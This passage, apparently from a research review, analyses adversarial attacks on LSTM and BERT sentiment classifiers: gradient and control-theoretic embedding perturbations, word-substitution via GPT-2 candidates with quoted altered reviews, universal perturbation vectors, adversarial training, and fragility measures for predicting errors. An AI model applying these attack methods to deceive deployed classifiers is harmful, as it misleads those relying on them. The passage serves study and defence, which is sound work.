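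This took an average of 9.18 replacements in reviews averaging 71.06 words. The label changed for every review, but this 100% success rate means little because the procedure continues until the label changes. The number of replacements is more informative, but Papernot and colleagues measured it on their training reviews. The LSTM classified all of those correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so new reviews might need fewer replacements or more.

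The gradient in this attack depends on the whole review. In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020) instead choose each change as the LSTM processes the review, using only the current word and state. This takes one pass, so the computation grows in proportion to the review's length.

### Steering the hidden state

The method comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system through its inputs. Here the LSTM is the system, and the perturbations of the embeddings are the inputs that steer its state. Deka and colleagues choose a function $V$ of the state that is small in the region belonging to the original class and grows as the state leaves it. At word $t$ they add

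$$d_t = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(E_t^{\top}\,\nabla V\big)$$

to the embedding. As before, $E_t$ describes how the new state responds to a change in the embedding, and $\alpha$ is the amount by which each number in the embedding changes.

Take the readout $w = (2, -1)$ from the first section and an embedding of two numbers, and suppose that

$$E_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

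Raising the first number by a small amount raises the score by 0.8 times that amount, and raising the second raises it by 0.4 times the amount. The rule therefore reduces both numbers to lower the score. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the score falls by 0.12. The other three combinations of signs change it by −0.04, 0.04 and 0.12, so choosing signs at random has no effect on average.

For the film reviews, Deka and colleagues used a related rule that pushes the state away from where it would have been without the attack. If $e_t$ is the difference between the two states, the perturbation is approximately $\alpha E_t^{\top} e_t$. This push can only increase the distance between the states, although the network's own dynamics may still reduce it. The rule gives no direction while $e_t$ is zero. It also ignores the readout, and a larger distance does not necessarily change the score, as the two-dimensional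 example in the first section showed.

Deka and colleagues prove that a perturbation can make the two states move apart steadily if the network's own dynamics satisfy a certain condition. Their example is a $\tanh$ network without gates. For a single unit with recurrent weight $u$ and no other input, the condition requires $\cosh^2(uh) < u$ for every state $h$ between −1 and 1. The condition fails at $h = 1$, where the left side is at least $1 + u^2$, which is always greater than $u$. The guarantee can apply only in part of the state space, since bounded states cannot keep moving apart.

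Their upper limit on the distance is more useful. It grows exponentially with how strongly one state affects the next, but only in proportion to how strongly the words affect the state. Recurrent weights therefore matter more for this limit than input weights.

A step-by-step attack can miss the best change because it ignores the later words. With the matrix $A$ of the previous section and a readout that uses dimension 1, the rule based on $V$ would push dimension 1 directly, and after ten steps only 0.35 of the push would remain. The same push in dimension 2 would have grown to 7.75 times its original size. In practice, ignoring later inputs may weaken the attack only slightly. On a sine-wave signal, Deka and colleagues compared their rule with an optimised perturbation that took the whole signal into account, and both changed the label with high confidence. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent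 Models* (Joe, 2022) describes an attack that predicts the coming inputs and achieves, on average, 98% of the performance of an ideal attack that knows them. The next words of a review are probably harder to predict than the next values of a smooth signal.

### From a computed change to a real word

Deka and colleagues' film-review classifier has 64 hidden values and 64 memory values, and takes word embeddings of 50 numbers as input. It classified 82.7% of the test reviews correctly. Adding a computed perturbation to a word's embedding almost never produces the embedding of another word, so the attack needs a further step to produce readable text.

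For each word, GPT-2, an early language model, proposes replacements that fit the four words before it. A program that recognises parts of speech helps to filter them, and the 20 best candidates form a set $S$. The replacement is

$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v \in S,\;(v - x_t)\cdot d_t \,\ge\, 0} \|v - x_t\| ,$$

the candidate closest to the original word among those that lie at most 90 degrees from the computed direction. If the original word is itself among the 20, it satisfies the condition at distance zero, and the text stays as it is at that point.

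Much of the computed perturbation is lost in this step. The formula doesn't use the perturbation's length, and a limit of 90 degrees excludes only about half of all possible directions. The cosine between two random directions in 50 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.14. A candidate that meets the limit only by chance may therefore move just a seventh of its length in the intended direction, with the rest of the change in other directions. The jump to another word is also large enough to make the linear approximation unreliable. Deka and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of trying all the candidates and comparing their effects on the classifier's current output. With 20 candidates, this takes little computation, and it needs no linear approximation.

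Sato and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they looked for the word that best matched an unrestricted perturbation. In one review, the perturbation of the end-of-text marker pointed most closely towards "Analyze". When they allowed only directions towards neighbouring words, one perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse". Replacing "this" with "that" in "this sorry movie" changed a negative prediction to positive, although the meaning stayed the same.

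### Two altered reviews

Deka and colleagues print two examples of altered film reviews. One begins "this film is really bad, so bad that even christopher lee cannot save it" before the attack and "this film is really fantastic, so forgive that even christopher lee cannot believe it" after it. The attack replaced 9 of the 66 words, and the prediction went from 99.99% negative to 97.88% positive. They give no success rate for film reviews and no average number of replaced words.

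This corresponds to the score $z$ moving from −9.2 to 3.8, so the verdict changed despite a wide margin. The last replacement is followed by 31 unchanged words, including "never", "garbage" and a second complaint about the film. With forget gates of 0.9 and no feedback, only 4% of a change in the memory would have remained after those words. The change must have decayed more slowly in this LSTM, perhaps because it lay along a line of resting states like the one Maheswaranathan and colleagues found.

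The other example is a positive review, in which the attack replaced 32 of 100 words. "The story is thus made" became "the story is extremely flawed", and "ordinary times" became "terrible moments". A human reader might also find this version less favourable, in which case the new label would not clearly be an error. The altered negative review still reads as negative, but a classifier that only counts sentiment words might also change its prediction when "fantastic" replaces "bad". Deka and colleagues report no comparison with random choices from the same 20 candidates, which would be needed to show that the steering matters. Sato and colleagues' change of "this" to "that" is better evidence of a fault in the classifier.

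They report success rates for their networks with continuous inputs, where no word has to match the perturbation. A recurrent network without gates read images of handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 61% with perturbations of size 0.05 per pixel, to 30% at 0.1 and to 13% at 0.2. A GRU that recognised six activities from motion sensors misclassified 85% to 100% of the attacked signals for five activities, but only 21% for lying down. These rates don't measure how often the attack works on text.

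### Why random noise of the same size does little

The effects of random noise on different words largely cancel, whereas a worst-case perturbation pushes the score the same way at every word. A 66-word review with each word represented by 50 numbers has 3,300 dimensions, so random noise typically shifts the score about 57 times less than a perturbation of the same length along the gradient.

A worst-case perturbation that shifts the score by 13 would overcome the margin of 9.2 in the first example, while random noise of the same size would shift the score by only about 0.2. The gradient also contains the Jacobians of all the later words, so a step along it favours the high-gain directions that the readout uses.

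Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, tested a much more restricted perturbation. They added the same small vector $\delta$ to the embedding of every token in every text, and trained $\delta$ to maximise the average loss. They tested only BERT, not an LSTM. Without the perturbation, BERT's accuracy on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank was 92.9%.

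| Length of the added vector | Accuracy with the trained vector | Accuracy with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| 0.10 | 82.3% | 92.9% |
| 0.15 | 70.4% | 93.0% |
| 0.20 | 58.5% | 93.1% |

A constant random vector doesn't change sign from word to word, but in BERT's 768 dimensions, typically only about 1/28 of its length lies along any given gradient. The trained vector is small compared with the distances between words. Even at length 0.20, a token kept on average more than four of its five nearest neighbours. On a question-answering task with two labels, the same attack lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 49.9%, as one would expect if the vector pushed nearly all texts towards one label, as ten added positive words did in Donnelly and Roegiest's test.

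Gao and Oates also trained a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary. If these vectors were all equal, they would have the same effect as a single vector, so the best set must lower accuracy at least as much as the best single vector. Yet accuracy at length 0.20 was 60.8%, slightly higher than with the single vector. Their training evidently didn't find the strongest perturbation, so BERT may be more vulnerable than the table shows.

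Adding the same vector $\delta$ to every embedding in an LSTM is equivalent to changing its biases. For the forget gate, $W_f(x_t + \delta) + b_f = W_f x_t + (b_f + W_f\delta)$, and the same holds for the other gates and the candidate value. A small shift can have a lasting effect. If $W_f\delta$ lowers the input to a forget gate by 0.2, a gate of 0.95 falls to 0.94, and after 20 words the direct path retains 29% of the memory instead of 36%. It would take an experiment on an LSTM to find out whether a vector as small as those in the BERT test could do serious damage this way.

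### Punctuation and stop words

Worst-case perturbations are unlikely to occur by accident. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) examined a more ordinary problem, in which developers prepare text differently for training and for use. They trained classifiers on cleaned text and tested them on raw text, or the other way round. Cleaning included removing punctuation and, in the harsher version, stop words (very common words such as "of" and "the"). They compared an LSTM with two layers of 512 units, a convolutional network (which looks for patterns in short stretches of text) and BERT.

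The table gives the results for the harsher version. Each pair lists the accuracy with matching preparation, then the accuracy with the mismatch. The LSTM and the convolutional network could adjust their embeddings during training. "Unknown" means that the added tokens were missing from the vocabulary, so they all shared a single embedding. BERT has no such case because it breaks rare words into pieces.

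| Test | LSTM | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Treebank, tokens added | 77.4% → 76.0% | 75.9% → 75.6% | 84.1% → 86.8% |
| Sentiment Treebank, unknown tokens added | 75.6% → 63.2% | 76.2% → 59.8% | – |
| BBC news topics, tokens added | 95.3% → 92.7% | 96.6% → 95.2% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| BBC news topics, unknown tokens added | 96.8% → 72.9% | 97.4% → 91.7% | – |
| Sentiment Treebank, tokens removed | 77.9% → 74.7% | 77.4% → 74.7% | 90.9% → 81.8% |
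| Question types, tokens removed | 86.0% → 69.2% | 86.4% → 46.4% | 96.9% → 48.8% |

Miyajiwala and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is somewhat more sensitive than the convolutional network. That is true for the news topics, but the LSTM coped best by a wide margin when stop words were removed from questions. With fixed embeddings, the LSTM's accuracy on the Treebank fell from 72.6% to 51.7%, close to chance, when unknown tokens appeared. Milder cleaning that left stop words in place had little effect on the LSTM in most tests.

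These perturbations are not small. When the added stop words were unknown, about half of all tokens in the Treebank test set had the same embedding. In the question task, removing stop words left about three words per question. Stop-word lists usually include "who" and "where", which often reveal whether the answer is a person or a place. Without those words, a classifier lacks information it needs, however stable its hidden state is.

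The LSTM in this study also bases its prediction on the highest value each hidden dimension reaches anywhere in the text, instead of on the last hidden state. One added token can therefore affect the readout even if its effect on the state fades within a few words. Accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions, because one that becomes wrong cancels out one that becomes correct.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

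A classifier can train on worst-case perturbations to become less vulnerable to them. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, were early to apply this idea to text. Their main model is an LSTM with 1,024 hidden dimensions, which they first trained as a language model. For each labelled review they calculate the gradient perturbation described in the first section and add a second term to the usual loss,

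$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p\big(Y_n \mid X_n + r_n\big) ,$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled reviews and $r_n$ the perturbation of review $n$, which has length $\epsilon$. The network must therefore give a high probability to the correct label both with and without the perturbation.

Training could satisfy this condition in a trivial way. If it made all embeddings 100 times longer and all input weights 100 times smaller, the network would compute the same function, but a perturbation of fixed length would have only a hundredth of its former effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embeddings. From each embedding they subtract the average over the vocabulary and divide by the standard deviation, weighting every word by its frequency:

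$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}} .$$

They also tested virtual adversarial training, which penalises any change in the predicted probabilities. It doesn't need correct labels, so it can use another 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Sato and colleagues later repeated these experiments with their own code. The table shows the share of IMDb test reviews that each network misclassified.

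| Training | Miyato and colleagues | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% | 7.05% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% | 6.74% |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% | 6.44% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 6.12% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 5.69% |

The methods rank in the same order in both studies. Normalising the embeddings did not lower the error by itself, since the ordinary network of Miyato and colleagues misclassified 7.33% of the test reviews without it. Adversarial training corrected a net total of about 300 of the 25,000 test reviews, while random noise applied to the same labelled reviews corrected about 50. Sato and colleagues restricted the perturbations to directions towards real words and reached an error of 6.08%, practically the same as without the restriction.

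Virtual adversarial training raised the error on short Rotten Tomatoes film-review snippets from 17.9% to 19.1% in the original experiments, but lowered it from 17.4% to 14.3% in the repetition. Miyato and colleagues suspect that their error rose because the millions of unlabelled reviews outweighed the few labelled ones, so the network learned to resist perturbations at the expense of classifying reviews correctly.

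Neither study measured how perturbations spread through the hidden state. Miyato and colleagues did measure the adversarial loss on test reviews, and it was lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training, although it rose again late in training. But a lower adversarial loss doesn't prove that the LSTM amplifies changes less. For a positive review with predicted probability $p$, the perturbation raises the loss, to first order, by

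$$\epsilon\,(1 - p)\,\|\nabla z\| ,$$

where $\nabla z$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embeddings. Training can reduce this either by making the score less sensitive or by making the network more confident. If $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the increase shrinks to a tenth while the sensitivity of the score stays the same. The penalty in virtual adversarial training also becomes smaller with greater confidence.

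The perturbations in this training are also much smaller than word replacements. When they compared losses or trained their networks, both studies used a perturbation with a total length of 5 across the whole review. After normalisation, a typical embedding of 256 numbers has a length of 16, and a review of average length, with 239 words, has a total length of about 247. By an estimate from the angle between "good" and "bad" in the ordinary network, the two embeddings are about 14 apart, so replacing one with the other is nearly three times as large a change as the training allows for the entire review. Miyato and colleagues accordingly present their method as a way to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence against attackers.

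Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. In the ordinary network, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words occur in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth, and "good" fell from fourth to thirty-sixth among the neighbours of "bad". Swapping the two words therefore became a larger perturbation. The network should respond strongly to this swap, because it changes the meaning of the review.

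## Do misclassified texts have less stable hidden states?

If small changes grew more in texts that an LSTM misclassifies, developers could use that growth to flag possible errors without knowing the correct labels. A direct test would be to perturb many texts, measure how far the hidden states move apart, and compare correctly and wrongly classified texts. A brief literature search found no study that does this for an LSTM text classifier. One may exist, but for now the evidence is indirect.

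Some experiments from earlier sections come close to testing this. Wei and colleagues tracked the loss on misclassified reviews across epochs but did not compare these reviews with correctly classified ones. Miyajiwala and colleagues altered texts but recorded only the accuracy. Labiosa and colleagues measured how far hidden states moved, though in transformers. They averaged the states over all tokens and calculated one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy averages. But the errors they tried to repair all came from the noise, whereas a warning system would have to detect errors on unaltered texts.

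### Two meanings of divergence

"Divergence" can refer to two comparisons. The first is the distance $\|h'_t - h_t\|$ between the hidden states of a text ($h_t$) and its perturbed copy ($h'_t$) after word $t$, which measures stability. The second compares a text with other texts, for example by taking the distance from its hidden state to the average state of correctly classified texts after the same number of words. This measures how unusual the text is for the network.

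The two measures can disagree. A favourable review in old-fashioned language may follow an unusual path through the hidden states and still be stable and correctly classified. Both measures can also miss an error. A sarcastic review full of praise may follow the same path as a sincere one, and noise added to its embeddings may fade within a few words. Both measures are then low even though the LSTM misclassifies the review.

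With a linear readout, the network labels a negative review "positive" only if the review's last hidden state lies on the positive side of the boundary. Misclassified negative reviews therefore always end in a different region from correctly classified ones, whatever caused the error. To learn more from hidden-state paths than the predicted label already shows, researchers have to compare texts with the same predicted label, such as the positive and negative reviews that the network classified as positive.

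Large jumps in the hidden state can be part of correct classification. *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* shows the paths of hidden states for correctly classified IMDb reviews. In one positive review, "powerful" is the first word that clearly settles the classification, and "wonderfully", "strong" and "fascinating" cause particularly large jumps. A classifier needs to respond to such words, so large jumps are not a problem in themselves.

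### Three invented reviews

The table illustrates the difference between instability and error with three invented reviews in a two-class model. We add noise of total length 0.1 to their embeddings, in the most harmful direction, and assume that the score responds linearly. The gain is the change in the score per unit of noise.

| Review | Predicted label | Margin | Gain | Largest change in the score | Noise needed to reach the boundary |
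|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film from start to finish" | Positive (correct) | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "Slow in places, but I stayed to the end" | Positive (correct) | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| "Wonderful, if you need a nap" | Positive (wrong) | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |

The enthusiastic review's score changes most, but it stays at 3 or above, so its label doesn't change. The lukewarm review has half the gain, yet its score can fall from 0.4 to −0.1, which changes its label. The sarcastic review's score hardly changes with the noise, and its label remains wrong. A warning based on gain would flag the enthusiastic review, and one based on closeness to the boundary would flag the lukewarm one, so both would miss the misclassified sarcastic review.

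For a gain $g$ and noise of length $\epsilon$, the first section's condition for a changed label becomes $g\,\epsilon > |z|$, or in logarithms

$$\ln g - \ln |z| > \ln \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

For noise of 0.1, the threshold is 2.30. The three reviews reach 0.92, 2.53 and −1.39, in table order. Doubling the gain has the same effect on how easily a label changes as halving the margin, so a study that measures only how easily labels change can't distinguish high gain from a small margin.

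### Fragile examples

Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*, rank texts by such a combined measure. They use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a small change $\eta$ in the input:

$$G = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x)^{\top}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\eta^{\top} G\,\eta .$$

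The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions, here the predictions before and after the change. Datta and colleagues leave out the factor ½, which doesn't affect the ranking. The largest eigenvalue of $G$, $\lambda_{\max}$, belongs to the direction in which the prediction changes most. Datta and colleagues call a text with a high $\lambda_{\max}$ fragile.

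With two classes, the eigenvalue has a simple form. The gradient of $\ln p$ is $(1-p)\nabla z$ for the positive class and $-p\,\nabla z$ for the negative one, so

$$\lambda_{\max} = p\,(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|^2 .$$

The last factor is the square of the gain. The factor $p(1-p)$ depends only on the margin and falls from 0.25 at the boundary to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Their product is about 1.8 for the enthusiastic review, 6.0 for the lukewarm one and 0.018 for the sarcastic one, which is misclassified and yet the least fragile of the three.

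Datta and colleagues tested the measure on an LSTM, among other classifiers. For 1,000 Yelp reviews, they repeatedly replaced 10% to 20% of the words with close neighbours in GloVe, a set of word embeddings, and counted how often the predicted label changed. For the LSTM, the correlation between this frequency and $\lambda_{\max}$ was 0.38 on the Yelp reviews, and 0.26 and 0.31 on two collections of news articles. They also searched along the most sensitive direction for the smallest change that reversed the label. More fragile texts tended to need smaller changes, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.40.

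These correlations are real but modest, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only 14% of the variation. The contrast is sharper at the extremes, where word replacements changed about 85% of the labels among the most fragile Yelp reviews and about 10% among the least fragile. The paper's text gives no separate figures for the LSTM. Some of these label changes may have been justified, because words with similar embeddings can have opposite meanings, as we saw with "good" and "bad".

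In one fragile review, replacing "favorite" with "preferred" turned a positive prediction negative, and so did replacing Kirsten Dunst with another actor. The review calls the film "a toss up", and Datta and colleagues observe that fragile reviews tend to mix praise and criticism. The classifier still labeled their example of a robust review negative after they changed "worst" to "best", "poorly" to "brilliantly" and several other words to their opposites. Some criticism remained, so the label may still have been right, but a prediction that doesn't change after so many reversals may also mean that the classifier is missing relevant information.

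It is less clear whether fragile texts are misclassified more often before anyone alters them. The least fragile texts kept an accuracy of nearly 100% under small perturbations. If accuracy here means agreement with the correct labels, hardly any of these texts were misclassified originally, which would be evidence for a link between fragility and error. But Datta and colleagues use "accuracy" almost interchangeably with the share of predictions that stay unchanged, and they don't report the original error rates of the two groups. Even a clear difference in error rates could come entirely from the factor $p(1-p)$, because classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on texts with wide margins.

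### The Lyapunov exponent of a single text

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent leaves the margin out of its formula. For a text $x$ with $T$ words, the largest exponent is

$$\lambda_T(x) = \frac{1}{T} \ln \sigma_1\big(J_T\,J_{T-1} \cdots J_1\big),$$

where the Jacobians come from the states that the LSTM passes through while reading this text, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of their product. Unlike the exponents that Wei and colleagues measured on zero vectors, this one describes growth during the reading itself.

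The total gain is better than the exponent for comparing texts of different lengths, because the exponent is an average per word. A gain of 10 gives an exponent of 0.115 over 20 words but only 0.0115 over 200 words, even though the change that reaches the readout is equally large in both cases.

The gain can also depend on the margin, even though the formula doesn't mention it. The one-unit cell from the second section, running without input, shows how. The boundary between its two basins is at zero, which is also the decision boundary if the readout takes the sign of the hidden state. Multiplying the slopes along ten steps gives the following gains for a small change in the initial cell state, with the hidden state adjusted to match:

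| Initial cell state | Cell state after 10 steps | Gain | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 6.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.39 | −0.09 |

The gain is highest at the boundary and falls with distance from it. A text that leaves this cell near zero therefore has a high gain and a narrow margin. If such texts are misclassified more often, gain will correlate with error even if it adds no information beyond the margin.

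Gain is not necessarily higher near the boundary. If the score were a linear function of the embeddings, the gain would be the same for every text. Datta and colleagues found that $\lambda_{\max}$ was highest near the boundary in a two-layer, non-recurrent network that separates two clouds of points. However, $p(1-p)$ alone is 14 times as large at the boundary as at a margin of 4, so $\lambda_{\max}$ would show this pattern even if the gain were constant. To see how closely gain and margin are related in a trained LSTM, one would have to plot them against each other.

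### Deleting words from right and wrong predictions

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues treated correctly and wrongly classified sentences separately. They used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, to sort sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five classes. It chose the right class for 46.3% of the test sentences. They deleted up to three words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words and checked whether the prediction changed.

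They wanted to compare methods that estimate how much each word contributes to the score of the correct class. In correctly classified sentences, they first deleted the words that supported this class most, to see how quickly the prediction became wrong. In misclassified sentences, they started with the words that counted most against it, to see how quickly the prediction became right. They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and the most informative method scores 100. That method sets each word's embedding to zero in turn and measures the change in the correct class's probability.

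| Choice of words to delete | Correctly classified sentences | Misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times embedding | 66 | 31 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |
| Effect of removing each word on the probability | 100 | 100 |

The squared gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in a word's embedding, and it did worse than chance on misclassified sentences. Arras and colleagues explain that it has no sign, so low values mark unimportant words, such as stop words, rather than words that contradict the correct class. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the score to divide it among the words and keeps track of signs, did much better. An LSTM's local sensitivity to a word is therefore a poor guide to whether that word caused an error.

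The table cannot show which group of sentences is more stable. Each column has its own scale, and the two groups lost different kinds of words. Deletions can also only lower accuracy for sentences that start out correct and raise it for those that start out wrong. A fair comparison would delete words by the same rule in both groups and count every change in the predicted label.

The LSTM correctly labelled "never engages us" negative, but it also gave "it never fails to engage us" a negative label. Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong effect of "fails" overshadowed "never". The LSTM also labelled both "a must-see film" and "never a must-see film" very positive, so it responded too little to an added word that should have changed the label.

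### Sensitivity that the task requires

A good classifier can't be completely stable, because plausible changes to a text can alter its correct label, as adding "not" often does. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) measure how much of this sensitivity a task requires in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*. They distinguish it from adversarial brittleness, where a classifier's output changes although the correct label doesn't.

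Their measure begins with a set $P$ of words in a text $x$. A language model, XLNet, fills these positions with alternatives that fit the rest of the sentence. If $f$ is the sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1, the sensitivity to this set is the variance of $f$ over the alternatives,

$$s(f, x, P) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P\big).$$

The block sensitivity of the text is the largest total obtainable by dividing its words into non-overlapping sets and adding up the sets' variances. Roughly, it counts the places where a separate change could reverse the label. Since no formula gives the correct label, Hahn and colleagues take $f$ from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. When they used people's labels instead, the sensitivities of individual sentences had a correlation of 0.85 with those from RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's quirks don't explain the results.

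"A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a block sensitivity of 0.93. Replacing "witty" hardly affects the label, because the other adjectives make a positive replacement likely. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" has a sensitivity of 1.88, and Hahn and colleagues found three separate places where a change reverses the label. In general, sensitivity was higher when a sentence contained both positive and negative phrases. Datta and colleagues also noticed this mix of positive and negative phrases in fragile reviews.

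A bidirectional LSTM was more likely to misclassify sentences with higher block sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues used block sensitivity and sentence length to predict whether the LSTM would classify each of 445 Treebank sentences correctly. The coefficient for sensitivity was −1.16 and highly significant, while length had no significant effect. If the coefficient is per unit of block sensitivity, a rise from 0.93 to 1.88 would divide the odds of a correct prediction by three, lowering an accuracy of 95% to about 86%. This is the clearest link between sensitivity and error on individual texts, but the sensitivity was measured with RoBERTa and doesn't show how much input changes grow in the LSTM's hidden states. The analysis also doesn't account for the LSTM's margin or confidence.

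Hahn and colleagues also calculated block sensitivity from the LSTM's own predictions. For the sentences that the LSTM classified correctly, these values had a correlation of 0.36 with RoBERTa's. For the misclassified sentences, the correlation was only 0.15 and not significant. The reported p-value of 0.21 implies about 70 misclassified sentences, too few for a precise estimate. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.09, although their own regression for the same comparison gave 0.004. The result suggests that the LSTM's sensitivity doesn't match what the misclassified sentences require, but it doesn't show that the LSTM is more sensitive on them.

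On RTE, a harder task, the LSTM was clearly not sensitive enough. The task is to decide whether one text follows from another, and small changes often reverse the answer. The LSTM was stable, with a block sensitivity of about 0.5 for all inputs, because it had not learned the task and did no better than chance.

### Too little and too much sensitivity

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* that LSTMs can also be too sensitive to input changes. They trained LSTMs to label strings of zeros and ones. In one task, the label depends on whether 4 particular positions out of 40 contain an even or odd number of ones, so only a change to one of these 4 positions reverses the correct label. LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the training strings but hardly more than 50% on new ones. On related tasks with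 strings of length 50, LSTMs that overfitted were much more sensitive than the correct function and had learned to respond to positions that should not affect the label.

Necessary sensitivity by itself doesn't determine how hard a task is for an LSTM. When the label depended on all 40 positions, so that changing any one of them reversed it, LSTMs learned the task easily because they only had to track whether the count so far was even or odd. But when Hahn and colleagues trained an LSTM on random functions of up to 15 positions, it still performed almost at chance on the highly sensitive ones after 100,000 training steps.

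Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured sensitivity in LSTMs trained on film reviews. In one test they replaced each word ten times with a random word from the vocabulary, and in another they added Gaussian noise to each word's embedding ten times. In both, they counted how often the label changed. Models that were more sensitive to replaced words had a larger generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy), but sensitivity to embedding noise was not notably correlated with the gap.

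The second result does not rule out using small embedding noise to detect errors, because the noise in this test was very strong. It had a variance of 15, so it changed each number in an embedding by about 3.9 (root mean square). If the embeddings kept roughly the scale of PyTorch's default starting values, the noise moved each 128-dimensional embedding by a distance of about 44, almost three times the distance of about 16 between two random words.

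The generalisation gap is also a property of a whole model. Two LSTMs could both classify 85% of the test reviews correctly after reaching 100% and 90% in training. Their gaps would be 15 and 5 percentage points, although they would make the same number of test errors. The correlation with replaced words comes from a plot that combines LSTMs, transformers trained from scratch and RoBERTa, which was less sensitive and more accurate, so differences between the types of model could account for part of the correlation. Within a single LSTM, the more sensitive texts could still be classified as accurately as the others.

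### Unusual state paths

Software testers have studied the other meaning of divergence, in which a text's path through the hidden states differs from the usual ones. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) models a recurrent network as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition between them. It divides the range of hidden states into intervals and treats each region as one abstract state. The sequence of regions a text passes through is called its trace. The paper defines two measures of similarity between traces and uses the model to detect adversarial inputs, among other things.

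A trace can count as unusual when the product of its transition probabilities is low. For example, if a text makes three transitions that occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the training texts, its trace has a probability of 0.01. A text whose three transitions each have a probability of 0.5 follows a more familiar path, with a trace probability of 0.125. However, the product shrinks as texts get longer. At 0.5 per transition, an ordinary 200-word review has a trace probability of about $10^{-60}$, so without a correction for length the measure mainly separates long texts from short ones.

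The later *DeepSeer* (2023) defines regions by grouping similar hidden states with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits overlapping clusters to them. These clusters can follow the states the network produces, whereas a grid also divides up empty space. *DeepSeer* presents the resulting diagram to users who want to find faults in a network.

*DeepCover* (2024) comes closest to an error signal, because it uses a recurrent network's trace to predict whether the network's output is wrong. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen error receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Features from *DeepCover*'s abstract states gave higher AUCs than features from a grid like that of Du and colleagues, across several kinds of recurrent network and several datasets.

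One of the most useful features was how often training inputs had visited the abstract state in which the new input ends, with an importance of 0.134. The least useful was the probability of the whole trace, with an importance of 0.006. An unfamiliar final state therefore appears to predict errors better than an improbable path does. This may again be an effect of the margin. Training tends to push texts away from the decision boundary, so few training texts end near it, and a rarely visited final state may just be one with a narrow margin. Comparing this predictor with one that uses only the margin would show whether the trace adds any information. Neither predictor measures how far a change to a state spreads.

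### A test for an error signal

Whether divergence predicts errors on held-out texts after accounting for margin, length and confidence remains to be tested. A simple comparison of averages can't settle this, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 reviews have narrow margins and 300 of them are misclassified, while 9,000 have wide margins and 900 are misclassified. Noise produces an average divergence of 5 in the first group and 1 in the second, for both right and wrong predictions. Across all the reviews, average divergence is then 2 for misclassified texts and about 1.3 for correctly classified ones, even though it doesn't differ between them within either group.

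The misclassified reviews then have an average divergence of 2.0, compared with 1.3 for the correctly classified ones. But once we know a review's margin, its divergence doesn't help us predict whether it is misclassified.

A decisive test would begin with a trained LSTM and a large set of reviews that it has not seen. For each review, the experimenter runs the original and several copies with small noise on their embeddings, and records how far the last hidden states and the scores move apart. The noise should have the same total length for every review, since otherwise longer reviews would receive more of it. A logistic regression then relates these measurements to the errors:

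$$\ln \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 \ln T + \beta_3\, p_{\max} + \beta_4 \ln g ,$$

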